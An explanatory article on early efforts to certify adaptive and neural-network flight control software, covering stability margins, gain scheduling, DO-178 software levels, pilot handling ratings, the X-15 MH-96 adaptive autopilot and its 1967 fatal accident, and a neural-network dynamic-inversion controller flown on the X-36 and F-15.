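# Early attempts to certify adaptive and neural-network flight control software

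## What flight control software does and how it is approved

Adaptive flight control software changes its own settings in flight in response to how the aircraft is behaving. Engineers began work on it in the 1950s, and from the 1990s some of them built it around neural networks, which store what they have learned in adjustable numbers called weights. The armed forces have used adaptive software in guided bombs, but *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study for the US aviation authority, found no use of adaptive systems in civil aviation.

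### The feedback loop and its margins

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick sends an electrical signal to a computer, which moves the control surfaces through actuators, usually hydraulic ones. Sensors measure the aircraft's motion, such as how fast the nose is rising. A control law, a set of equations in the software, compares that measurement with what the pilot has asked for and calculates a surface movement that should correct the difference. The sensors then measure how the aircraft responds, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

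A gain is the number by which the computer multiplies an error to get a command. Suppose the pilot asks for the nose to rise at 5 degrees per second, the gyroscopes measure 3, and the gain is 2 degrees of elevator for each degree per second of error. The computer then commands 4 degrees of elevator. With a gain of 0.5 it would command 1 degree, and the aircraft would feel sluggish. With a very high gain, each correction overshoots in the opposite direction from the last, and the aircraft oscillates.

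Delay makes this worse, and every loop has some because filters, computers and actuators take time. When the aircraft pitches slowly up and down, a slightly late correction still mostly opposes the motion. As the motion gets faster, the same delay takes up more of each cycle, until at some frequency the correction arrives half a cycle (180 degrees) late and pushes with the motion. If the loop returns a disturbance of that frequency at full strength or more, the swings grow.

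Engineers measure how far a control loop is from instability in three ways. The gain margin is the factor by which the gain could rise before the loop became unstable. The phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees of a cycle, that the loop could tolerate at the frequency where it returns a disturbance at its original strength. The time-delay margin is the same lag in seconds, found by dividing the phase margin by that frequency. For example, if one cycle at that frequency lasts 1.26 seconds, a phase margin of 45 degrees, or an eighth of a cycle, allows about 0.16 seconds of added delay. A common design rule requires a gain margin of 2 and a phase margin of 45 degrees.

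Designers need these margins because they work from a model of the aircraft, and no real aircraft matches its model exactly. In *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, the computer scientist Rushby mentions dents, paint, dirt on the surfaces and the distribution of weight. The airworthiness rules for large aeroplanes never mention margins. As Wilkinson and colleagues point out, they require behaviour that a flight test can show. Quick pitching oscillations must die away rapidly, and the aeroplane must return close to its trimmed speed after a disturbance. Engineers use the margins to argue that an aircraft that passes those tests will still behave this way when it is dirty, heavy or slightly bent.

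### Gain scheduling

Faster air makes a control surface more powerful, so one gain cannot work across the whole speed range. Suppose that on an aircraft flying at 150 knots, one degree of elevator speeds up the nose's rotation by 2 degrees per second every second. At 300 knots, the air pressure on the surface is four times as great, and the same degree of elevator produces 8. The designers store a gain of 2.0 for the slow condition and 0.5 for the fast one. Gain times effectiveness is 4 in both, so the aircraft feels the same to the pilot. If they kept the gain of 2.0 at 300 knots, the loop would be four times as strong as intended, and a gain margin of 2 would not be enough to keep it stable.

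Between the two conditions, the software blends the stored gains. At about 237 knots the air pressure lies midway between them, the elevator's effectiveness is 5, and a straight-line blend gives a gain of 1.25. The product is now 6.25 instead of 4, or 56 per cent too strong. That is still inside the margin but uses up a good part of it. Storing a third gain, 0.8, for that speed corrects the error. Real schedules grow in this way. According to Rushby, they often contain as many as 30 gains, each of which needs certification, and the blending between them requires further work.

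This is manageable because nothing in the table changes after delivery. NASA engineer Jacklin (2008) explains in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* that a gain-scheduled controller is a classical fixed controller at any one steady flight condition. A test crew can hold 300 knots, knowing that the gain is 0.5, and measure the response. The result applies to every aircraft of the type that later flies at that condition with the same configuration. Jacklin adds that a fine enough grid can cover virtually any set of conditions that designers can define in advance.

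### Why designers wanted a controller that learns

A gain schedule looks up parameters that designers computed beforehand, whereas an adaptive controller adjusts its parameters in flight based on its own measured performance. The adaptive controller's gain at 300 knots might be 0.5 on one flight and 0.7 on the next because of the performance it measured in between.

Adaptive control is attractive because it could handle conditions that nobody can define in advance. Jacklin argues that a gain schedule covering every upset, every degree of surface failure and every extent of damage would need infinitely many entries. With ten surfaces, twenty possible jam angles and thirty flight conditions, there are 6,000 cases of a single jam and another 540,000 cases of paired jams. These counts exclude surfaces with pieces missing. It is more practical to fix the structure of the controller and let a learning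 rule find the values that suit the aircraft's current condition. Designers also had more modest aims, such as trimming each aircraft for efficiency and reducing the number of gain schedules.

Rushby did not accept that the risk of damage justified adaptive control. Advocates cited the DC-10 that lost its hydraulics and crashed at Sioux City, and the Boeing 737 whose rudder swung hard over near Pittsburgh. Rushby thought the right answer in both cases was a better aeroplane. Rushby also found it almost impossible to state useful assumptions about damage, and without stated assumptions a certifier has nothing to check the controller against. The first objection is strongest for airliners, whose makers can add a hydraulic line or an actuator, whereas fighter designers have to expect damage of any kind. Jacklin also warns that software able to make rapid changes to rescue a damaged aircraft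 could, if it malfunctioned, make an undamaged one unflyable.

### Approval: severity, levels and the one-in-a-billion target

A new airliner cannot enter service until an aviation authority has issued a type certificate, its formal finding that the design meets the airworthiness rules. In the United States that authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and in the European Union it is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The authority approves software as part of the aircraft or equipment that carries it, rather than issuing the software its own certificate.

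Engineers first list the ways each function of the aircraft could fail and grade the consequences. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines five grades, with an allowed probability for each. DO-178, the industry standard for airborne software, assigns a software level to each grade, and the level determines how many objectives the developer must meet.

| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178C |
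|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or an overwhelmed crew | about 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, possible injuries | about 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | about 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
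| No safety effect | Inconvenience | no limit | E | 0 |

A fly-by-wire control law whose failure could lose the aircraft is Level A.

The figure of one in a billion goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, the British authority estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that a tenth of them came from faults in aircraft systems. This gave an allowance of one in ten million for all systems together. The authority assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred ways for its systems to fail catastrophically and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each one in a billion. The target therefore applies to each kind of catastrophic failure separately. The FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, and it does not accept a low calculated probability as sufficient if experience suggests that the failure can happen.

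Nobody can demonstrate such a rate by flying, because a thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than a century to log a billion hours. Engineers calculate it from the failure rates of parts and the independence of backups. That method suits pumps and circuit boards, which fail at measured rates. Software mistakes are different, because every copy of the program contains them and they take effect whenever particular inputs occur. The FAA notes that developers have traditionally found mistakes in simple systems by exhaustive testing, but in complex systems they may be unable even to determine all the states that need a test. For those systems they rely on development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors, with more rigour where the consequences are worse.

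### DO-178 in outline

RTCA, a private association of aviation organisations, publishes DO-178, and its European counterpart EUROCAE issues the equivalent standard as ED-12. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* describes the guidance as a set of objectives, activities that can satisfy them, and evidence that they have been met. Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), following the guidance is an acceptable way to satisfy the airworthiness rules, but it is neither compulsory nor the only way. In practice, Jacklin observed, industry generally read the earlier edition, DO-178B, as a set of requirements because nobody had defined an alternative.

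A developer begins by giving the authority a Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, which describes what the software does, its level and how the developer will meet the objectives. Much of the discussion then goes through a Designated Engineering Representative, an engineer whom the FAA authorises to make certain findings on its behalf and who is often employed by the manufacturer. Jacklin points out that DO-178B has no criteria for deciding whether a plan is good enough, so the representative and the FAA have to judge. Past approvals help them do this, but there are none for adaptive controllers.

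The requirements come next, each written so that a test can check it, such as "the elevator command shall never exceed 20 degrees." The developer traces every requirement forward to the code that implements it and the tests that exercise it, and traces the code back to a requirement to ensure that the software contains no unrequested functions. Rushby summarizes this as requiring the code to do exactly what the specification says. Structural coverage then measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. At Level C, the tests must run every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At Level A, they must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, a rule that acts only if speed is high *and* the landing gear is up needs three tests at Level A: one with both conditions true, and one with each condition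 false while the other stays true.

In the FAA's usage, validation establishes that the requirements are correct and complete, and verification establishes that the design meets them. Jacklin uses the terms a little differently, with validation meaning the testing of finished code against its requirements. The distinction matters because, as Jacklin describes, software can do exactly what its designers specified and still be wrong if they specified the wrong thing. For a fixed controller the mistake is usually a missing test condition, but for an adaptive one, according to Jacklin, the requirements themselves may be only vaguely known.

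### How test pilots rate an aircraft

An aircraft that is stable in analysis can still be hard to fly, so flight researchers also ask pilots to rate how it handles. *The Use of Pilot Rating in the Evaluation of Aircraft Handling Qualities* (Cooper and Harper, 1969) set out the scale that the field adopted, and Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) still lists handling-quality scales among the industry's accepted tools. Measuring how accurately a pilot holds a target can't replace these ratings, because a good pilot can get nearly the same accuracy from a poor aircraft as from a fine one by working harder, which leaves less attention for other tasks.

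The pilot flies a defined task and then answers up to three questions. The first is whether the aircraft is controllable, and a "no" gives a rating of 10. The second is whether the pilot can achieve adequate performance with a tolerable workload, and a "no" gives 7, 8 or 9. The third is whether the aircraft is satisfactory without improvement. A "no" gives 4, 5 or 6, and a "yes" gives 1, 2 or 3. Military specifications group the ratings into three levels of handling quality. Level 1 covers ratings up to 3½, Level 2 covers ratings from there to 6½, and Level 3 covers worse ratings for aircraft that the pilot can still control.

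Cooper and Harper treated the numbers as a ranking and cautioned engineers against doing arithmetic on them as if the steps were equal. If one pilot gives a 3 and another a 7, an average of 5 hides that one was satisfied and the other could not do the task adequately. A rating also applies only to the task flown, so the same aircraft may earn a 2 in cruise and a 7 in close formation.

Some of the worst ratings come from pilot-induced oscillation. The pilot also acts as a feedback loop, watching the nose and correcting it, with a gain that rises when the task becomes urgent. The US National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) explains that pilot and aircraft oscillate when their combined phase margin falls to zero, as any other feedback loop would. Pilots score the tendency on a separate scale from 1 to 6. A 1 means no undesirable motion. At 4, oscillations develop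 whenever the pilot tries to control tightly, and the pilot has to ease off or abandon the task. At 6, even normal control can set off a growing oscillation, which stops only when the pilot lets go of the stick or holds it still.

In 1997 the FAA had no equivalent to the military requirements on pilot-induced oscillations. The FAA's *Topic 15 Pilot Induced Oscillations Recommendation Report* (2020) addresses them under the general rule that a transport aeroplane must be safely controllable and manoeuvrable, and includes recommended guidance. The National Research Council found several useful criteria for predicting oscillations in which the aircraft responds in proportion to the stick, but no general criteria for those in which an actuator reaches its speed limit or the aircraft's response changes partway through. An adaptive controller is designed to change the aircraft's response during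 flight.

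## Self-adjusting autopilots of the 1950s and 1960s and the X-15 accident

A gain schedule requires measurements of the aircraft's speed and altitude, and its designers must know beforehand how the aircraft will behave across the full range of both. These requirements were hard to meet for the fastest aircraft of the 1950s. The most extreme was the X-15, a rocket-powered research aeroplane that a B-52 bomber released at 45,000 feet. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) records flights to 354,200 feet. Dynamic pressure, which comes from the oncoming air and determines how much force the control surfaces can produce, ranged from almost nothing to 1,889 pounds per square foot. Pilots relied on pressure instruments for speed and altitude only below Mach 2 and 80,000 feet, but the X-15 flew more than three times as fast and four times as high. A controller that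 set its gain from the aircraft's response would need neither air data nor an accurate aerodynamic model.

Engineers proposed several ways to build a self-adjusting autopilot. The control theorist Hovakimyan lists the MIT rule among them. It compares the aircraft's motion with that of a reference model, a simple equation for how the aircraft should respond, and keeps adjusting each gain in the direction that shrinks the squared difference. In 1958 Rudolf Kalman proposed estimating the aircraft's characteristics in flight and calculating the best gains from the estimates. Honeywell's cruder scheme raised the gain until the control loop was about to go unstable and held it there.

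The US Air Force concluded in 1956 that self-adjusting autopilots were feasible in theory, then paid for tests on F-94 and F-101 jets. Those aircraft could not fly fast or high enough for a full trial, so in June 1959 the Air Force ordered a system for the X-15. The system, Honeywell's MH-96, first flew on 20 December 1961, on the third of the three X-15s. The other two kept a stability system whose gains the pilot selected by hand.

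### How the MH-96 set its gain

High gain makes an aircraft follow commands almost regardless of its aerodynamics. In a simple loop where the gain times the effectiveness of the control surface is 20, the aircraft reaches 20/21, or 95 per cent, of the rate of rotation that the pilot asked for. If the surface loses half its effectiveness, the aircraft still reaches 10/11, or 91 per cent. Honeywell therefore designed the MH-96 to find the highest gain that the aircraft could tolerate at each moment.

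1. The pilot's stick sent an electrical signal to the reference model, which for pitch had a time constant of half a second. If the pilot asked for 10 degrees per second, the model reached 6.3 after half a second and 8.6 after a full second.
2. The system subtracted the rotation that the gyroscopes measured from the rotation of the model, multiplied the difference by the gain, and moved the tail accordingly.
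3. The gain rose until the loop began a small, steady oscillation, known as a limit cycle. The gain at which this happens is the critical gain.
4. A filter passed only signals near the frequency of that oscillation. A circuit measured their size and compared it with a fixed reference. If the oscillation was too large, a motor turned the gain down, and if it was too small, the motor turned the gain up.

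*Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2008) gives the signal that drove this gain changer as *y* = |*G*δ| − *k*, where δ is the controller's output, *G* is the filter and *k* is the reference. A positive *y* lowers the gain and a negative *y* raises it. When thicker air doubled the effect of the tail, the oscillation grew and the gain fell by about half, as it would have under a gain schedule. But the MH-96 deliberately ran its actuator loop with almost no gain margin, whereas the usual design rule calls for a margin of 2.

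Honeywell also used the gain to manage the reaction controls, small rockets that turn the aircraft above the atmosphere, where the tail is useless. Since a high gain meant thin air, the system switched the rockets on automatically when the average gain rose to 90 per cent of its maximum and off when it fell to 60 per cent.

### What pilots and engineers learned in flight

The gain changer could set the gain too low or too high. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* (1970), explain that turbulence, structural vibration, electrical noise and the pilot's stick movements all contain some energy at the frequency the filter let through. The circuit responded to these signals as if they were a limit cycle and lowered the gain. A large, slow signal drove the electronics to their limits and masked the small oscillation, so the circuit kept raising the gain past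 the critical value.

Too much gain could be dangerous, while too little seldom mattered because even the minimum gave acceptable handling. The X-15 used its horizontal tail for both pitch and roll, so when the tail was already moving at full speed to control one, it could not also control the other. NASA describes two flights in which the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll for this reason. One began with a modest pitch command while the gain was at its maximum.

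Pilots noticed the adaptation very little in most phases of flight, and they gave the adaptive aircraft and the two fixed-gain aircraft close ratings. The fixed-gain system let the damping vary but kept it good enough that oscillations died quickly, and pilots could not feel the difference from the MH-96's constant damping. The exception was the return to the atmosphere, where the MH-96's higher gain took effect early and removed most of the swings before the air became dense. One pilot called the adaptive aircraft vastly superior in ballistic flight and entry, but several of the pilot's reasons, such as the autopilot's ability to hold an attitude and a better-placed control stick, did not depend on an adaptive gain.

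In a simulator study, engineers changed the stability of the simulated X-15 so much that it was unflyable without assistance, but it still handled acceptably with the MH-96. The hardware was also reliable. In 65 flights, only two persistent failures affected performance.

### 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams of the US Air Force was to climb to about 250,000 feet and carry out a full list of experiments. One used a motor-driven probe, mounted in a pod on the right wingtip, that had never run on a high-altitude flight. Barshi, Statler and Orr note in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* that managers had not required environmental tests of such equipment because they did not consider it critical to the flight.

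The B-52 released the X-15 at 10:30:07. One minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the probe's motor began to arc, and for nearly three minutes it put electrical noise into the aircraft's systems. Adams reported warning lights for the flight-data computer and the instruments. The noise also reached the MH-96 and repeatedly drove its gains down and slowed their recovery.

At 10:31:34 Adams switched the main attitude instrument to a second, precise-pointing mode that pilots used only occasionally. He then rocked the wings for an experiment, banking further than planned, and the nose began to drift slowly to the right. At 10:32:28 he reported that the pitch and roll dampers had dropped out, and he re-engaged them within seconds.

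By then the low gains had switched off the automatic rockets. According to Thompson and Welsh, they stayed off for all but brief periods of the flight above the atmosphere. Nothing in the cockpit showed this. The aircraft still responded whenever the plan called for a manoeuvre, because the rockets happened to have just come back on.

The X-15 peaked at about 261,000 feet. At 10:33:05 Adams began using the left-hand stick, which controlled the rockets directly, and turned the nose further from the flight path, apparently because he misread the attitude instrument. The ground controller told him at 10:33:25 that he was in "real good shape". By 240,000 feet the aircraft was flying sideways, and at 10:34:01 Adams reported a spin.

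During the spin, the pilot's large commands and the fast rotation saturated the electronics, and all the gains rose to their maximum. About ten seconds in, a circuit meant to detect a broken gyroscope disconnected the yaw-rate signal because the rotation had passed 20 degrees per second. The yaw damper stopped working, again with no warning to the pilot.

The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet, upside down in a 45-degree dive. The air thickened quickly, but the pitch gain did not decrease. At 10:34:37 the tail began to swing through 20 degrees at its top speed of 26 degrees per second, or one full cycle every second and a half. The tail could no longer damp the aircraft in pitch or roll. Seventeen seconds later the X-15 began to break up, and Adams was killed.

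### What the adaptive gain caused and what it did not

A caption on Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight* cites a NASA report that attributed the crash to a "stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller". This explanation fits the last seventeen seconds reasonably well but leaves out the three minutes before the spin, when several things went wrong together.

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the electrical fault triggered the accident, but it would have done much less harm if the MH-96's automatic rockets had not depended on the gain. Thompson and Welsh judge that low gain would have mattered little on a flight within the atmosphere, and that the automatic rockets would have resisted Adams's mistaken turn if they had been working. Engineers had seen a version of this problem on the simulator years earlier, when a sharp stick movement lowered the gain enough to cut off the rockets.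 They fixed it with a filter for large, slow inputs and a more tolerant switching rule, but designed neither for continuous electrical noise.

The turn was a human error that the cockpit made easy. Barshi and colleagues point out that one instrument served two purposes, and that Adams's control movements were consistent with him reading it as though it were still in its normal mode. The accident board instead emphasised disorientation. According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, the board named vertigo as a contributing factor because it found no other explanation for Adams's failure to notice the drift. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected his flying during the climb or the experiments. Their finding does not cover the descent, but the misread instrument explains the wrong turn there without vertigo.

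Ground controllers could have ended the mission early. Their data had turned erratic one minute into the flight, and they knew about the warning lights and the lost dampers. They continued to tell Adams that his heading was good, apparently because the control room had no display of the aircraft's heading, which the board recommended adding.

The adaptive gain was mostly responsible for the final oscillation. Limit cycles also occurred without it, and *Operational Experiences and Characteristics of the X-15 Flight Control System* (Tremant, 1962) had reported them on the X-15's ordinary stability system at high gain and high dynamic pressure. Thompson and Welsh list changes that would have prevented this one, including faster actuators and separate surfaces for pitch and roll, but they write that the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved" because it was supposed to work despite such practical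 limits. Barshi and colleagues add that Adams was meant to disengage the MH-96 when he took the left-hand stick, and that doing so would probably have prevented the oscillation. He might still have failed to pull out of an inverted dive at nearly five times the speed of sound.

NASA studied the accident again decades later because it was considering adaptive control for new vehicles. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) describe the accident as the only one in aerospace to have killed a crew member aboard a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

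### Flying the accident again with a modern controller

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky asked whether a controller built on later theory would have saved the flight. They published a first version of their study in 2008 and a fuller one, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, in 2010. For the 2008 version they simulated the X-15 and a copy of the MH-96, with an automatic controller replacing the pilot to follow the planned path. When there was no fault, the simulated aircraft stayed within about 1 per cent of its peak altitude and 3 per cent of its top speed.

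The simulation represented the electrical disturbance as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right half of the horizontal tail, starting 80 seconds into the flight. The copy of the MH-96 failed in a way that resembled the accident. The heading drifted and paused near 15 degrees, and then the aircraft left its path near the peak of its flight and fell into a spin with the autopilot's gain in a limit cycle. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or Adams's recovery from the spin.

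The replacement started with a gain schedule for ten conditions along the planned path, and an adaptive part corrected the schedule's commands in flight. It measured more of the aircraft's motion than the MH-96 did and accounted for how pitch, roll and yaw affect each other. It also accounted for the actuators' limits, so it did not adapt to errors that arose only because a surface had reached its limit. After the same fault, the damaged surface was only as effective as one limited to 6 degrees instead of 30. The new controller completed the flight with close to normal accuracy, although the actuators spent long periods at or near their limits.

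This is good evidence that the newer design tolerates the sudden loss of most of one tail surface, a fault the MH-96 cannot handle. Dydek and colleagues claimed in 2008 that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with modern controllers, but the simulation cannot support so broad a claim. Other accounts of the accident describe noise that lowered the gains and shut off the rockets, rather than a lasting loss of one tail surface. Barshi and colleagues write that the noise ended eight seconds before Adams reported the spin. The simulated aircraft had an engine, two tail surfaces and a rudder but no reaction controls, so the simulation could not reproduce the failure that mattered most above the atmosphere. It also did not include a pilot, so it could not account for a misread instrument.

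Dydek and colleagues also worked from the radio transcript because they believed no recorded flight data were available, although Thompson and Welsh had printed traces of the gain, attitude and tail position in 1970. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, used reconstructed flight data and gave more weight to the electrical and instrument failures that shaped Adams's decisions. The proof behind the modern design, given by Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky in *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, shows that the aircraft's motion stays bounded if the commands vary slowly enough. That condition is hard to guarantee when a pilot is trying to recover from a spin.

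### Why scheduled gains won

Thompson and Welsh had already argued against adaptive gains in 1970. The X-15s with fixed gains had handled satisfactorily beyond Mach 6. Better electronics were improving fixed-gain systems, and designers could add the features pilots liked, including the hold modes, without adaptation. If one gain was not enough, designers could store several. Thompson and Welsh held that an adaptive system had to show a distinct advantage over this simpler design to justify its complexity, and in their experience it had not.

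Some military aircraft used adaptive gains anyway, including the F-111, an American strike aircraft that Australia also flew. *Determination of the Pitch and Roll Gain Limits for the F-111C* reports that the aircraft's self-adaptive system reached higher gains in normal flight than the manufacturer, General Dynamics, had indicated. The Australian test unit that measured the gains needed them for trials of flutter, a vibration that draws energy from the airflow, and it fitted a manual gain changer so that crews could set the worst-case gains themselves. With a gain schedule, the test crew could have read the highest gain from a table.

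NASA continued the research on an F-8 fighter that it had converted to digital fly-by-wire. *NASA's advanced control law program for the F-8 digital fly-by-wire aircraft* (Elliott, 1977) describes studies of adaptive laws for possible flight tests. The design in *Adaptive control laws for F-8 flight test* (Stein, Hartmann and Hendrick, 1977) was closer to Kalman's idea than to the MH-96. It estimated the aircraft's main characteristics by finding the values that best fit its measured motion, then calculated the gains from those values, so it did not have to hold the loop at the edge of instability. Stein and colleagues, at Honeywell, reported its performance on NASA's F-8 simulator.

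## A neural network that corrects an inverted aircraft model, and the X-36 flights

In the 1990s Anthony Calise and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed an adaptive controller that keeps one rough model of the aircraft, treats it as exact, and trains a neural network in flight to cancel the resulting error. Unlike Honeywell's controller for the F-8, it does not estimate the aircraft's characteristics. *Nonlinear Adaptive Flight Control using Neural Networks*, by Calise and Rysdyk, describes the design for a tiltrotor, an aircraft whose rotors swing upwards so that it can hover. The US Air Force funded flights of a related design on the X-36, a small tailless jet, and NASA later used Calise's scheme on an F-15.

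### From the pilot's command to the surface position

The design uses dynamic inversion. An ordinary aircraft model predicts the acceleration that a given control surface position will produce. Dynamic inversion runs the model backwards to calculate the surface position that should produce the acceleration the designer wants. The method suits aircraft whose behaviour changes sharply with speed and attitude, but it is vulnerable to errors in the model, as the Boeing engineers Brinker and Wise had shown. Calise's group added the network to compensate for those errors.

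The equations are simplest for pitch. Let θ be the pitch angle, the angle of the nose above the horizon. A prime marks a rate of change, so θ′ is the pitch rate and θ″ is the pitch acceleration.

The pilot's command first enters a reference model, which turns it into a smooth target for the aircraft to follow: an angle *r*, a rate *r*′ and an acceleration *r*″. For the tiltrotor, Calise and Rysdyk chose a reference model that settles to within 5 per cent of the commanded angle in 1.5 seconds, which gives Level 1 handling under the military helicopter standard. The controller then measures the tracking error, *e* = *r* − θ, and works out the acceleration to command:

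*v* = *r*″ + *k*₁*e* + *k*₂*e*′ − *n*

*k*₁ and *k*₂ are fixed gains on the error and its rate of change, and *n* is the network's output. Engineers call *v* the pseudo-control because it is an acceleration, which the controller still has to convert into a control surface movement.

The rough model does the conversion. In that model the pitch acceleration is *Ax* + *B*δ, where *x* stands for the measured motion of the aircraft, *A* for the acceleration that this motion causes, δ for the angle of the surface and *B* for the acceleration that each degree of surface adds. Setting the sum equal to *v* and solving for δ gives the inversion:

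δ = (*v* − *Ax*) / *B*

If *A* and *B* were exactly right, the aircraft would accelerate at *v*. They never are, so the real acceleration is θ″ = *v* + ε, where ε is the inversion error. Subtracting this from *r*″ and putting in the expression for *v* gives the equation for the tracking error:

*e*″ + *k*₂*e*′ + *k*₁*e* = *n* − ε

If the right side were zero, this would be the equation of a damped spring, and any error would die away at a rate the designer sets through *k*₁ and *k*₂. The inversion error ε acts as a force on that spring. If the network's output equals ε at every moment, the force cancels and the aircraft follows the reference model. The network therefore has to match a single changing number that captures everything the designers do not know about pitch.

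### How the network finds the error

The tiltrotor's network is a weighted sum, *n* = *w*₁β₁ + *w*₂β₂ + …, where the *w*s are weights and the βs are basis functions, which the computer calculates from sensor measurements. Calise and Rysdyk formed the basis functions by multiplying items from three groups. The first group contains the airspeed and its square, because the force on a surface grows with the square of the speed. The second contains the aircraft's motion and the pseudo-control *v*, and the third contains attitude angles. Each group also includes a constant, so the products include simple terms as well as complicated ones. This produces dozens of basis functions for pitch alone.

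The weights start near zero and change throughout the flight, which makes this an online-learning network. Each weight follows the same rule:

*w*′ = −Γ(*s*β + μ|*s*|*w*)

*s* = *e*/*k*₁ + (1 + 1/*k*₁)*e*′/*k*₂

The learning signal *s* combines the tracking error with its rate of change. The adaptation gain Γ sets how fast the weights change for a given error, and μ is a small positive number. The proportions of the two terms in *s* come from a stability proof in which Calise and Rysdyk show that the errors and weights stay bounded under certain conditions.

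When the aircraft lags behind the reference model, *s* is positive and every weight with a positive β falls. This lowers *n*, which raises the pseudo-control because *n* enters it with a minus sign. The error changes a weight more when its β is large and has no effect on it when its β is zero. A mistake that appears only at high speed therefore mostly alters the weights that multiply speed.

The term with μ pulls every weight back towards zero while there is an error. Calise and Rysdyk added it because the network's input in steady flight varies too little to determine each weight separately, so the weights can drift. Larson, Burken and colleagues, in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, describe the same term in the F-15's version of the rule as a way to limit the weights' growth.

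### An elevator at half strength

In the earlier gain-scheduling example, each degree of elevator at 300 knots gave the aircraft a pitch acceleration of 8 degrees per second squared. For simplicity, suppose that nothing else pitches the aircraft, so *A* is zero and *B* is 8, and that *k*₁ and *k*₂ are both 4. The pilot pulls up, and the reference model's acceleration *r*″ is a steady 4 degrees per second squared. If the elevator is working normally, the inversion divides 4 by 8 and commands half a degree of elevator, and the aircraft accelerates at 4 degrees per second squared.

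If the elevator loses half its effect just as the pull-up begins, the model still has a *B* of 8, so the controller still commands half a degree. The aircraft accelerates at only 2 instead of 4, so the inversion error ε is −2.

The fixed gains respond first. The aircraft falls behind until *e* reaches 1 degree, when *k*₁*e* adds 4 to the pseudo-control. The elevator then moves to 1 degree and the acceleration returns to 4. But the aircraft stays 1 degree behind for as long as the pull-up lasts, because this part of the controller adds acceleration only while there is an error. A larger *k*₁ would reduce the error, but the loop would tolerate less delay. The tiltrotor's gains correspond to a *k*₁ of 36, which would leave an error of a ninth of a degree.

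The network can remove the lag completely. Its output has to reach −4, twice the initial error, because each correction makes the controller move the weakened elevator further and so increases the inversion error. At an output of −2, the pseudo-control is 6, the aircraft accelerates at 3, and ε has grown to −3. At −4, the pseudo-control is 8, the elevator moves 1 degree, the aircraft accelerates at 4, and ε is also −4, so the tracking error can be zero. Because the network's output changes the pseudo-control, which is one of its inputs, Calise and Rysdyk pass the pseudo-control through a function that limits its size before the network uses it. This guarantees that there is some output that equals the inversion error it produces.

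A network with the single basis function β = *v* would need a weight of −0.5, since −0.5 × 8 is −4. The same weight works for other commands. If the pilot pulls twice as hard, the pseudo-control becomes 16, the elevator moves 2 degrees, and the aircraft accelerates at 8 with no lag. A network whose only basis function was a constant could also have learned to output −4 during the first pull-up, but that output would be wrong for any other command. The inputs the designers choose therefore determine whether the network learns how the aircraft responds in general or only a correction for the last manoeuvre.

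The learning rule gives an estimate of how long this takes. Half a second into the pull-up, before the network has learned much, the aircraft is about 0.18 degrees behind and falling further behind at 0.58 degrees per second. That makes *s* about 0.23 and the pseudo-control about 7. With an adaptation gain of 0.1, and leaving out μ, the weight is falling by 0.16 per second. At that rate it would reach −0.5 in about three seconds, although the rate changes as the error grows and then shrinks. Doubling the adaptation gain would double the rate.

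Designers cannot simply choose the fastest learning setting, because the pilot and the network are correcting the same error at the same time. According to Larson and colleagues, the network must adapt quickly enough to help the pilot of a damaged aircraft, but without learning transients that interfere with the pilot's control.

### Repair without a diagnosis

The controller in the example received no report that the elevator had weakened. Its learning rule uses only the difference between the aircraft's motion and the reference model's, and any fault that affects the pitch motion changes that difference.

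The network corrects for a jammed surface in the same way. Suppose the elevator has two halves that each contribute 4 of the 8, and the left half sticks at 1 degree. The working half then acts like the weakened elevator above, and the stuck half adds a constant acceleration of 4. The inversion error is now −0.5*v* + 4, which a network can match with a weight of −0.5 on the pseudo-control and a constant term worth 4. In steady flight, this correction moves the working half to −1 degree, which exactly cancels the stuck half. A different fault with the same effect on pitch would produce the same two numbers, so they don't identify the left elevator as the cause. A stuck half-elevator would also roll the aircraft, but the roll axis has its own copy of the scheme.

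Larson and colleagues group the inputs of the F-15's network by the kind of damage each helps it compensate for. Sensor measurements help with changes in the aircraft's own stability, such as those caused by losing part of a wing or tail. Control commands help when control surfaces have lost some of their effect. Constants help when the aircraft no longer flies straight with the controls centred.

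Other engineers prepared a response to each failure in advance. In August 1998, Boeing (1998) announced flight tests of a reconfigurable control system on the F/A-18E/F Super Hornet for one failure, the loss of the actuator that moves a horizontal tail surface. This approach helps with certification because engineers can test the response to a known failure before delivery. It becomes harder to use as the list of failures grows, because the software has to work out which one has happened. If its model differs slightly from the healthy aircraft, the software can also report a failure that does not exist.

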